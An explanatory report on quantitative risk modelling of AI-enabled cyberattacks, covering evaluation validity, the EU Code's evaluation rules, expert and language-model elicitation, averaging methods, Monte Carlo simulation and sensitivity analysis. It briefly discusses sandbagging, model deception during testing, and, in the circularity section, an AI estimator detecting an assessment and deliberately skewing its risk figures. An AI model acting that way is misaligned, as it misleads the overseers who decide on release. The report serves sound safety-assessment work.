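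**Contamination.** If the solutions to a test were in the training data, an AI model can pass by recalling them. This is a particular concern for competition tasks and published vulnerabilities, because people often post the solutions online. If contamination raises the pass rate of incapable AI models from 15% to 50%, a pass raises the probability to only 0.31. Contamination therefore makes a pass weaker evidence of capability, while poor elicitation and sandbagging mainly weaken the evidence from failures.

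**Missing steps.** A test can be valid and still leave out what limits attackers in practice. Murray and colleagues use BountyBench to estimate how many groups would take up ransomware, but experts in their workshop argued that the hardest barrier for a newcomer is getting accepted by an established criminal operation. LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. An AI model that solved every task in BountyBench would not remove that barrier.

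To measure an AI model's full ability, evaluators often test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Murray and colleagues likewise assume that attackers have unrestricted access, because people have found ways around safeguards. They suggest that later risk models could include the probability that an attacker obtains such access.

That factor should apply to the uplift, not to the whole success rate. If attackers get past the safeguards half the time, the chance of a foothold is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 20%, or 25%. Halving 30% would give 15%, which is below the 20% that attackers achieved without AI, because it assumes that blocked attackers give up instead of writing their own emails.

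### What the Code requires of evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) addresses most of these problems by requiring evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. Providers can demonstrate it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and measures to keep test data out of training. External validity means that the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider might support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

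Providers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation skills must at least match those of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, so a provider that models an attack by a state agency must test with at least that agency's level of skill. Providers must also test the model with tools and software that match those people are likely to use with it.

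If a provider relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test them under attack, and the more its decision depends on them, the more thorough the testing must be. The evaluators need technical expertise, knowledge of the risk, and adequate access, computing power and time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the AI model before release, unless it falls under the exemption for similarly safe models, which also applies after release. A provider that has searched early and found nobody suitable may proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

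These standards apply to the full assessment. The Code also requires lighter tests at intervals throughout an AI model's life, and those don't have to meet Appendix 3, so a modeller should check which kind of test produced a score before using it.

The Code doesn't specify how to convert an evaluation result into a parameter, so a provider can meet every requirement in Appendix 3 without having a defensible way to turn a score into a probability of harm.

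### What a modeller needs from an evaluation report

The provider's report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risk and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must compare scores with human performance where possible, and across versions of the AI model and test settings. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A modeller can use the samples to check, for example, whether the AI model failed at a task or refused to attempt it.

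This covers much of what a risk model requires, but a report could satisfy the description and still leave the modeller guessing, as Murray and colleagues had to with the Cybench score. To be usable, it should contain:

- the result for each task, including tasks that evaluators skipped and why, since an overall percentage doesn't show which abilities the AI model has
- the number of attempts per task and how many succeeded, because one success in 30 tries and 30 in 30 imply very different attackers
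- the exact version of the AI model, its tools and computing budget, and which safeguards were active
- what the test left out, such as defenders, alarms or the need to find a target
- evidence of contamination or sandbagging, and how the evaluators looked for it
- the results of a comparison group without the AI model, if people took part, with the size of both groups and an interval for the difference
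- the step in the risk scenario that the evaluation was meant to inform

Some of this information could help attackers, particularly detailed results on biological or cyber tasks. A provider can give it to the modellers and the AI Office and publish only a summary, but outsiders then can't check the mapping from scores to parameters.

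## Getting estimates from experts and from language models

Even a complete evaluation report leaves most of a risk model's parameters to judgement, so modellers have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this that records who gave which number and why. A 1990 study of five American nuclear power plants used it to have several hundred experts estimate hundreds of parameters over several years, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi*.

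Jackson and colleagues think risk modellers rely on experts partly because evaluations leave out so much of what happens in a real attack. If so, a provider that needs expert judgement for almost every parameter might do better to pay for a more realistic evaluation.

### A Delphi-type procedure, step by step

Most elicitation procedures derive from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which the experts also talk to each other.

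1. **Selecting experts.** They need to know both the field, such as malware, and what AI models can do, and few people know both. They should also differ in background, since nine malware analysts may all overlook the same thing.
2. **Briefing.** The experts receive the scenario, the baseline, incident reports and some practice in estimating probabilities. The briefing also names the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI model can solve, which for Murray and colleagues means more than nine times in ten.
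3. **Private estimates.** For each parameter, every expert writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lies between those values, and their reasons. Research on elicitation suggests that people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves. But one expert's range may then carry 70% confidence and another's 90%, so the modeller has to convert them to a common level.
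4. **Discussion.** A facilitator asks the experts to explain the highest and lowest answers. This often reveals that they understood the question differently. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a risk modeller reports that this happens even with very narrow steps.
5. **Revision.** Each expert answers again, in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of the group.
6. **Aggregation.** The modeller combines the revised answers.

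### Calibration and weighting

An expert is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, or if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. A modeller can't judge this from a single estimate, but can check it by asking a set of test questions to which only the modeller knows the answers, such as how many ransomware victims there were in a particular quarter.

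Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, and only 12 of the ranges contain the answer. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly less than once in 2,000 tries, so this one is almost certainly overconfident. The modeller could widen the expert's other ranges or give their answers less weight. The best-known weighting scheme, Roger Cooke's "classical model", bases weights on both calibration and how narrow the ranges are, because otherwise an expert could earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

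The weights given to experts can change the combined estimate a great deal. If three experts estimate a probability at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the equally weighted average is 0.037. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is about 0.014.

It is hard to find enough good test questions. With only five, an overconfident expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 60% of the time has an 8% chance of a perfect score. An expert who is good at recalling last year's incident figures may also be no better than others at imagining how AI will change crime. Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the estimate much, either. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined an expert study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and for the 2050 projection they discuss, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one. Murray and colleagues give all their experts equal weight, which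 is reasonable for a small group without a long test.

### Combining the answers

The same three estimates give very different results depending on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1}{3} = 0.037$$

and the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.1} = 0.01$$

If the attack would cost €1 billion, the same expert estimates give an expected harm of €37 million with one and €10 million with the other.

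The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which. The probability then has a one-in-three chance of being 0.1, and that possibility accounts for most of the expected harm. But a single high answer can dominate the arithmetic mean. If the most worried expert says 0.5 instead of 0.1, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.17, while the geometric mean rises only to 0.017.

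The case for the geometric mean is strongest when all the experts are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors cancel when multiplied but not when added. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. If the least worried expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. It can also give probabilities that don't add up to one. In this example, it gives 0.01 for the attack succeeding and 0.962 for it failing. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities fixes this and gives a 0.0103 probability of success, but the result is still sensitive to low answers.

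For expected harm from rare catastrophes, the arithmetic mean is the better default, because the other method nearly erases a serious minority view that the risk is high. The modeller should publish the individual answers, and should choose the averaging method before seeing them so that it is harder to pick whichever average keeps the risk below the limit.

The result also depends on when the estimates are averaged. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Averaging the estimates for each step first gives 50% per step, or 25% overall. Calculating each expert's overall figure first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Murray and colleagues take the second approach. In each run of their simulation, they pick one expert at random and take every parameter from that person, so one expert's pessimism carries through all the steps.

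### Nine experts on one ransomware scenario

For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In each of two rounds, they estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a rationale for each of the 50 estimates. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

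The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about the chance of success at each step. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. But the disagreement still affects the result, since expecting 40 groups instead of 10 quadruples the estimated harm.

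Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. This doesn't test calibration, because an expert who gives a narrow range far from the group average may be right.

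One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels, perhaps out of carelessness or perhaps because they thought the benchmark had nothing to do with the parameter.

The discussion brought the experts closer together. The spread of their answers fell from 0.73 to 0.55 on Lorenz and Fritz's measure, so about three quarters of the original disagreement remained. This does not show whether the experts learned something or merely moved towards the majority. Nine of the 43 people invited took part, and the average might have been different if others had accepted. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend weeks on a study of it.

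### Language models in the experts' place

The nine cyber scenarios required thousands of estimates, far too many for the human panel. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and ways of thinking. One example profile is a specialist who tests large companies' security by breaking into their systems. For each estimate, the language model analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked for over- and underconfidence, and considered whether the result was realistic. A second round barely changed the quality of the estimates, so the researchers used only one round. A human expert then reviewed all the results for implausible values.

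The two panels could be compared on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel also estimated a larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Such a gap can arise even when the probabilities match, because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each half the human values, their total is one eighth as large.

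The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI model than from a weaker one, although by definition the stronger model could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that an easier benchmark task may have resembled the attack step more closely than a harder one did, or that their ranking of tasks by difficulty was wrong. The human experts saw all five tasks at once, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates.

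Before relying on simulated experts, the team ran four tests, which Quarks and colleagues describe in a 2025 technical report on simulated expert judgement. According to the summary by Murray and colleagues, the language model's estimates

- reflected how hard the benchmark tasks were for people
- rose with the AI model's capability
- moved in the right direction when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger
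- closely matched those of one of two human expert groups

In a separate check, estimates based on Cybench differed from those based on BountyBench by at most 3.6 percentage points for the same AI models. These are useful tests of consistency, but a language model could pass nearly all of them even if all its estimates were ten times too low.

### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

The two human groups came from an earlier workshop, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts estimated the chance that attackers could develop working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. In their own replication, simulated experts based on GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried group, and were therefore far from the other.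 The comparison does not show which group was right.

Lorenz and Fritz (Fritz also co-authored Murray and colleagues' cyber study) tried to measure accuracy more directly. They gave simulated panels the published scores of various AI agents on three cyber benchmarks, hid one score and asked for an estimate. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other scores. When the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden too, most of this skill disappeared. That is a fair sign that the panels used the evidence, but their task was easier than a risk modeller's. An estimator who knows how 19 agents scored can place the twentieth among them, but nobody has comparable data on how many criminals took up ransomware after each new AI model.

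The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. The discussion rounds made the simulated experts agree more but did not make them more likely to be right. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and by the differences between language models.

Other researchers have tested language models against known outcomes in medicine and statistics. In *AutoElicit* (2024), Capstick and colleagues had a language model play a domain expert and propose prior distributions, which are a statistical model's starting assumptions before it is fitted to data. When few labelled examples were available, these priors often made predictions more accurate, including predictions of urinary tract infections. Human experts could improve the priors further by adding advice in ordinary language.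 Selby and colleagues, in *Had Enough of Experts?* (2025), also found that such priors can improve accuracy and reduce the amount of data needed. But according to Jackson and colleagues, those results varied between language models and favoured contexts common in the training data. This is a serious drawback for systemic risk, where little has been written about the most worrying events. Jackson and colleagues add that the parameters of an AI risk model are much vaguer than a medical diagnosis.

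A language model can also match experts for the wrong reasons. Bownds's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which Loru and colleagues compared six language models' ratings of news outlets with experts' ratings. The ratings often matched, but the researchers suspected that the models relied on word associations rather than reasoning about the outlets. If so, agreement with experts on familiar cases is only weak evidence that the models would agree with them on unfamiliar ones.

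Human experts are also an imperfect standard, because a whole panel can be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey was close on several benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind the cyber estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* likewise reports that AI models' benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. These errors concern the progress of AI rather than the harm it causes.

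### The circularity objection

If language models estimate the parameters, AI systems help judge how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues raise two concerns. The estimator may share the blind spots of the AI model under assessment, because developers train both with similar methods and text. A more capable AI model might also detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers.

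Providers and regulators can avoid asking an AI model about itself by using a language model from a different company. Lorenz and Fritz found that two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted benchmark scores about as well as the leading commercial ones. Changing the language model also varies the estimates more than changing the persona does. After discussion, estimates from the same persona differed by 4.4 percentage points across language models, compared with only 0.5 points across personas on the same model. But different companies' models can still share a mistake. In the sea-level study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both estimated that ice sheets would add about 65 mm to sea levels by 2050 under high warming, while the human median was 120 mm. The two models' agreement isn't strong evidence that the humans were wrong.

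Modellers can also hide from the estimator which AI model is under assessment, since the estimator only needs to know the hardest task that model can solve. This prevents favouritism towards one product, though not a general tendency to play down the risks of AI. Testing the estimator on questions with known answers helps against honest errors but is much less effective against deliberate ones, because a deceptive AI model would mislead on the questions nobody can check. Human review catches absurd values, but a reviewer is unlikely to notice that a plausible number is 30% too low.

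Human panels have conflicts of interest too. A provider can choose experts who are known to be relaxed about AI, and some experts depend on AI companies for their income. Circularity is therefore a reason to control how language models are used, rather than to exclude them. But it does make their underestimates more worrying than their overestimates. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave much lower totals than the humans. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but if the humans were closer to the truth, a provider that relied on the language model would have released a more dangerous product than it realised.

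### Experts, forecasters or language models

The main argument for language models is that expert studies are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz say a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. If nine experts each worked 40 hours at $300 an hour, one scenario would cost $108,000, and nine scenarios nearly $1 million. Larger panels are possible when the questions are broader. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. But few people could answer 50 technical questions about ransomware, and fewer would answer them again each time a benchmark became too easy.

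Mistakes are also easier to find when an elicitation can be repeated quickly and at little cost. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their simulated experts estimated ransoms below the baseline. In their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts had multiplied the payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The same correction might have taken weeks of extra work with a human panel.

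Trained forecasters are easier to find than specialists in both AI and malware, and they have practice in turning vague beliefs into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants thought that some forecasters could match domain experts on certain questions, but doubted that they could do so on highly technical ones. A forecaster who doesn't know how attackers move through a network can't easily judge whether an AI model would help them. Murray and colleagues sensibly avoided this problem by having superforecasters question the experts' reasoning rather than supply the numbers. Other studies have asked both groups for estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters.

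Human experts also have a legitimacy that language models lack. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of automated estimates, even when they are as accurate as those from experts. Part of that scepticism is justified, because a regulator can question an expert about an estimate and hold them responsible for it.

A provider can combine estimates from language models, domain experts and forecasters. Language models can first estimate every parameter and identify which ones affect the total risk most. Domain experts can then spend their limited time on those parameters, with forecasters challenging their estimates. The experts should answer before they see the language models' figures, to avoid anchoring on them. They should prioritise the number of attackers and the damage per attack, because the simulated panels differed most from the human panel on these. If the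 experts and language models still disagree after everyone has checked the wording of the question, the provider should calculate the risk with both sets of values. If the risk is acceptable only under the language models' lower figures, the provider should get better evidence before release.

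## Computing the risk and its uncertainty

Once the modellers have a value for every parameter, they can calculate the expected harm. The formula is the one from the first ransomware example, written for any number of steps $k$:

$$H = N \times a \times (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_k) \times D$$

$H$ is the expected harm per year. The other symbols are, as before, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and the harm per success.

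The figures in this example are invented:

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Step 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Step 4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Step 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All five steps | 0.1512 | 0.2565 | 1.70 |
| Harm per success | €0.5m | €0.55m | 1.1 |
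| **Expected harm per year** | **€15.1m** | **€50.8m** | **3.36** |

Without AI, the attackers make 200 attempts a year and about 30 succeed. With AI, they make 360 and about 92 succeed. Expected harm more than triples, although none of the four factors below doubles, because the increases multiply: 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.70 × 1.1 ≈ 3.4.

Murray and colleagues call the increase in the total number of attempts "volume uplift" (here 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8) and the increase in the success rate "efficacy uplift" (1.70). Defenders have reason to separate the two, because higher volume gives them more attacks to fend off and higher efficacy makes each attack more likely to succeed.

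How much of the extra €35.7 million comes from the additional attempts depends on the order in which the factors change. Attempts add €7.6 million if they rise before anything else changes, but €16.9 million if they rise last. Shapley values, a method from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the harm, where the order makes no difference. Each factor's share is then the logarithm of its own ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the example, the success rate accounts for 44% of the uplift, attempts for 33%, the number of attackers for 15% and harm per success for 8%.

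### From single values to distributions

An expert who puts a step at 75% is rarely sure of it, so modellers replace each value with a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions, which can take many shapes but never go below 0 or above 1. The height of the curve at $p$ is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine its shape. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If both numbers exceed 1, the peak is at $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$.

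For step 2 with AI, suppose an expert thinks 75% is the most likely value, with a 5% chance that the true value is below 45% and a 5% chance that it is above 90%. Software adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until the curve matches these estimates, and here $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$ fit almost exactly. The mean of this distribution is 70%, lower than the most likely value, because the expert's range extends further below 75% than above it.

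The team uses the PERT distribution for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. This is a Beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum $A$ to a maximum $B$. If the most likely value is $m$, the mean is $(A + 4m + B)/6$. For example, with a minimum of 0 attackers, a most likely value of 60 and a maximum of 240, the mean is 80.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each distribution, multiplies them, records the harm and starts again, thousands of times. To apply this to the example with AI, let each step have a Beta distribution that peaks at the value in the table, with $\alpha + \beta = 10$. Let the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm per success each have a PERT distribution from zero to four times the most likely value. The results are approximately:

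| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | €4.5m |
| Median | €49m |
| Mean | €85m |
| 95th percentile | €280m |
| Chance that expected harm exceeds €100m | 27% |

The last row gives the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount, which a provider can compare with a limit. Murray and colleagues want risk models to produce results in this form.

Multiplying the most likely values gave €51 million, which is close to the median only because two errors nearly cancel. The most likely values put the chance of completing all five steps at 26%, which is too high because the mean is 18%. They also understate each quantity, whose mean is a third higher. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values directly is statistically unsound. The mistake is easy to make because experts tend to give their most likely value when asked for a best guess.

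A simulation also needs enough runs to capture rare outcomes. With 1,000 runs, it has a 90% chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 outcome. Murray and colleagues use 100,000 runs. More runs make the percentiles steadier, but they can't correct a bad estimate of the number of attackers.

### When the average is misleading

The mean in the example is well above the median because harm can't fall below zero but can rise to many times its usual level. If there are twice as many attackers as expected and each does three times the damage, harm is six times as high. A few runs like this raise the mean without moving the median.

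Losses from individual attacks are skewed in the same way. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues start from an average payment of $106,000, which they treat as a median. In survey data for such firms, the mean ransom demand was $1.7 million and the median was $0.33 million. Applying the same ratio to payments gives a mean of about $550,000, so using the mean instead of the median raises the ransom part of the harm about fivefold.

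A simulation can estimate the average annual loss correctly and still miss the risk of a catastrophic year. In the earlier example, an attack on a power grid causes €800 million in losses every ten years. If a modeller knew the cost and frequency exactly, every run of the simulation would return the average of €80 million a year. The chance of exceeding €100 million would then appear to be zero, even though losses would reach €800 million in about one year in ten.

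The simulation varies the modeller's estimate of average annual harm but leaves out random variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues' distributions also describe uncertainty about expected annual harm. If such a distribution puts 5% of its probability above $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that expected annual harm exceeds $1 billion, which is different from a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year. To estimate the chance of a loss that large next year, the modeller has to simulate individual years by drawing a number of successful attacks in each run and then a separate loss for each attack.

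The result then depends heavily on the distribution of losses. Suppose 99% of attacks cost €0.5 million and 1% cost €100 million. The mean is about €1.5 million, and the rare attacks account for two thirds of it. An expert asked for the most likely loss, the 5th percentile and the 95th percentile would correctly answer €0.5 million each time, and a distribution fitted to those answers would miss two thirds of the expected loss.

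PERT distributions make such omissions more likely because they have a maximum. Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions to exclude impossible values, but the bound can also exclude losses far larger than the expert had in mind. They acknowledge that damage per attack is probably "fat-tailed", meaning that rare, extreme losses contribute much of the expected harm, and suggest modelling those extremes separately. Systemic risk models should have to do this as a basic requirement. A modeller could start by asking experts how likely an attack is to cost more than €100 million, and how much attacks above that threshold would cost on average.

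### What assuming independence does

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the formula accounts for dependence between steps. But the estimates of these probabilities may share errors, which the formula leaves out. A modeller who underestimates how much an AI model helps with one step may underestimate its help with the others for the same reason.

Suppose the chance of success at each of five steps is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the modeller considers both values equally likely. If the five values vary independently, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

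$$0.5^5 = 0.031$$

If they move together, so that all are low or all are high, it is

$$\frac{0.2^5 + 0.8^5}{2} = 0.164$$

The overall chance is more than five times as high, even though the estimate for each step is the same. With 360 attempts a year and €0.55 million in harm per success, expected annual harm is about €32 million instead of €6 million.

The assumption affects the extremes even more. If the values move together, there is a 50% chance that expected harm is about €65 million and a 50% chance that it is close to zero. If they vary independently, all five are high in only 1 of 32 cases, so the modeller would put the chance of the €65 million outcome at about 3%.

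Dependence between uncertain inputs can lower the risk as well as raise it. Suppose an attacker needs only one of two routes to work, and each route's probability of working is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The chance that at least one works is 0.75 if the two probabilities are independent but 0.66 if they move together. Attempts per attacker could also fall as the number of attackers rises, for instance if more groups compete for the same victims.

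For the steps of an attack, though, there is good reason to expect AI capabilities to rise and fall together, since attackers may use the same AI model throughout. Workshop experts noticed this pattern in earlier AI models and attributed it to pre-training, the general training on large amounts of data that used to produce most of an AI model's capabilities. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI model for good results on chosen tasks, so its capabilities are less closely linked. Capabilities for the technical steps of an attack may therefore still move together, while the capability for ransom negotiation follows them less closely.

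Murray and colleagues capture some of this dependence by making the parameters of their Bayesian network depend on the benchmark results, so a more capable AI model changes many parameters at once. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert captures more of the dependence.

Neither measure fully covers the case where a benchmark is a poor guide to real attacks. If an AI model's score overstates its practical ability, it probably does so for several steps at once, and the experts may all make the same mistake. When a modeller can't estimate how strongly these errors are linked, it is better to calculate and report the risk both with independent values and with values that move together.

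### Results of the nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues ran the calculation for their nine cyber scenarios at two levels of AI capability. The lower level represents the best AI of October 2025, and the higher level represents a model that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench. AI models have since saturated Cybench, so the higher level is now the relevant one for parameters that depend on that benchmark. The results are based on simulated experts, except for a separate comparison on one ransomware scenario.

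With the AI of October 2025, expected harm rises in seven of the nine scenarios. It is higher still when AI solves both benchmarks.

| Scenario | Expected harm, October 2025 AI | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Rises most | One of the two largest increases in the number of attacks |
| Data breach | Rises | Many more attacks, but no better success rate |
| Access brokering | Rises | Better success rate, partly offset by another factor |
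| Denial of service | Rises | Better success rate, partly offset by another factor |
| Ransomware, small firms | Rises | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large firms | Falls | Slightly more successful attacks, but lower ransoms |
| Sabotage, small facilities | Rises | Successful attacks increase more than at large facilities |
| Sabotage, large facilities | Rises | Little help with sophisticated exploits until AI improves |
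| Espionage | Falls | All four main factors decrease |

The simulated experts thought AI would help amateurs most because it can already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. But across the nine scenarios there is no clear relationship between attackers' skill and uplift. The main cause of uplift also varies between scenarios, though it is never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. The attack steps AI helps most with are getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this too varies between scenarios.

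The two decreases deserve scepticism. The simulated experts argued that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower the mean. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers runs from 0 to 50 with a most likely value of 10, and the estimate with AI runs from 6 to 18 with a most likely value of 12. The most likely value rises by 20%, but the mean of the PERT distribution falls from 15 to 12. The calculation would then show AI reducing the number of attackers, even though the estimator expected an increase.

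Murray and colleagues give detailed figures only for ransomware against small firms. Their baseline is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m per year}$$

The success rate is 6.4%, not the 11% implied by the five main technical steps, because it includes four easier steps, such as finding and collecting the data. The damage consists of about $165,000 in expected ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs. With AI, the simulation gives these results:

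| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The baseline of $102 million comes from multiplying single values, while the most likely value of $103 million with AI is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so their closeness does not show that AI adds nothing to the risk. Multiplying the most likely values with AI in the same way gives about $260 million for the AI of October 2025 and $590 million for the higher level. These figures are crude for the reasons given above, but they can be compared with the baseline.

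The interval for the AI of October 2025 is also extremely wide, with an upper end about 200 times the lower end. With this much uncertainty, reporting the result in broad bands would be nearly as informative. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities.

The human experts were less certain than the simulated ones. Their estimates produced a distribution so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, and its upper tail grew heavier as AI became more capable. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. This is a serious weakness if simulated experts are used to estimate catastrophic risks, because they may understate uncertainty most for AI models that nobody has observed yet.

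The charts for all nine scenarios don't show the full uncertainty either. Their error bars cover only the middle 50% of the results with AI, and the baseline for comparison is a fixed average. If that baseline could be three times too high or too low, the uncertainty about the uplift is much greater than the bars show.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative, not as forecasts. They leave out improvements in defence, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. The access-brokering estimate also includes damage from later ransomware attacks, so adding up the results of the nine scenarios could count some damage twice.

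They do think the results can show the direction of change and help set priorities. That is reasonable for comparisons within one scenario, such as which step AI helps most. Ranking scenarios against each other is less reliable. The simulated experts tend to narrow the ranges, which lowers the estimated uplift most where the baseline was most lopsided, so a scenario could drop in the ranking for reasons unrelated to AI.

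### Using sensitivity analysis to set priorities

Sensitivity analysis can help a provider with limited time decide which parameters to investigate further and which dangers to reduce, but the two answers may differ. In the invented example, the success rate accounts for the largest share of the uplift, while most of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

The simplest sensitivity test changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their most likely values. As the number of attackers rises from its 5th to its 95th percentile (18 to 158), expected harm rises from €15 million to €134 million. As the chance of success at step 2 rises from 45% to 90%, expected harm rises only from €30 million to €61 million. Uncertainty can be measured by the variance of the logarithm of harm. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm per success together account for 85% of that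 variance, and the five steps account for the other 15%.

Good evidence about how many groups would take up the attack would therefore narrow this estimate much more than another hacking benchmark would. Whether that evidence is worth gathering depends on the provider's limit for expected harm. In the simulation, expected harm has only about a 1% chance of exceeding €500 million, so better evidence probably wouldn't change the decision of a provider with that limit. It has a 27% chance of exceeding €100 million, so better evidence could change the decision of a provider with that lower limit.

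Changing one parameter at a time can miss combined effects. Murray and colleagues instead use Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of harm shifts, on average, when one factor's value becomes known. They find that all four main factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty in their cyber models, which gives evaluators little guidance on where to start. However, their analysis uses a single success probability for the whole attack. Analysing each step separately might show that one or two of them need a better test.

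To compare safeguards, the modeller changes the parameters that each would affect and recalculates the harm. Starting from €50.8 million:

| Measure | Parameter | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model refuses to help with step 2 | Success rate of step 2 returns from 0.75 to 0.6 | €40.6m |
| The provider blocks automated attacks | Attempts return from 6 to 4 | €33.9m |
| Victims keep better backups | Success rate of step 5 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | €25.4m |

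The most effective measure here targets step 5, where AI made no difference. The best place to reduce harm is not necessarily where AI increases it, although a provider usually has more control over its own AI model than over other companies' backups.

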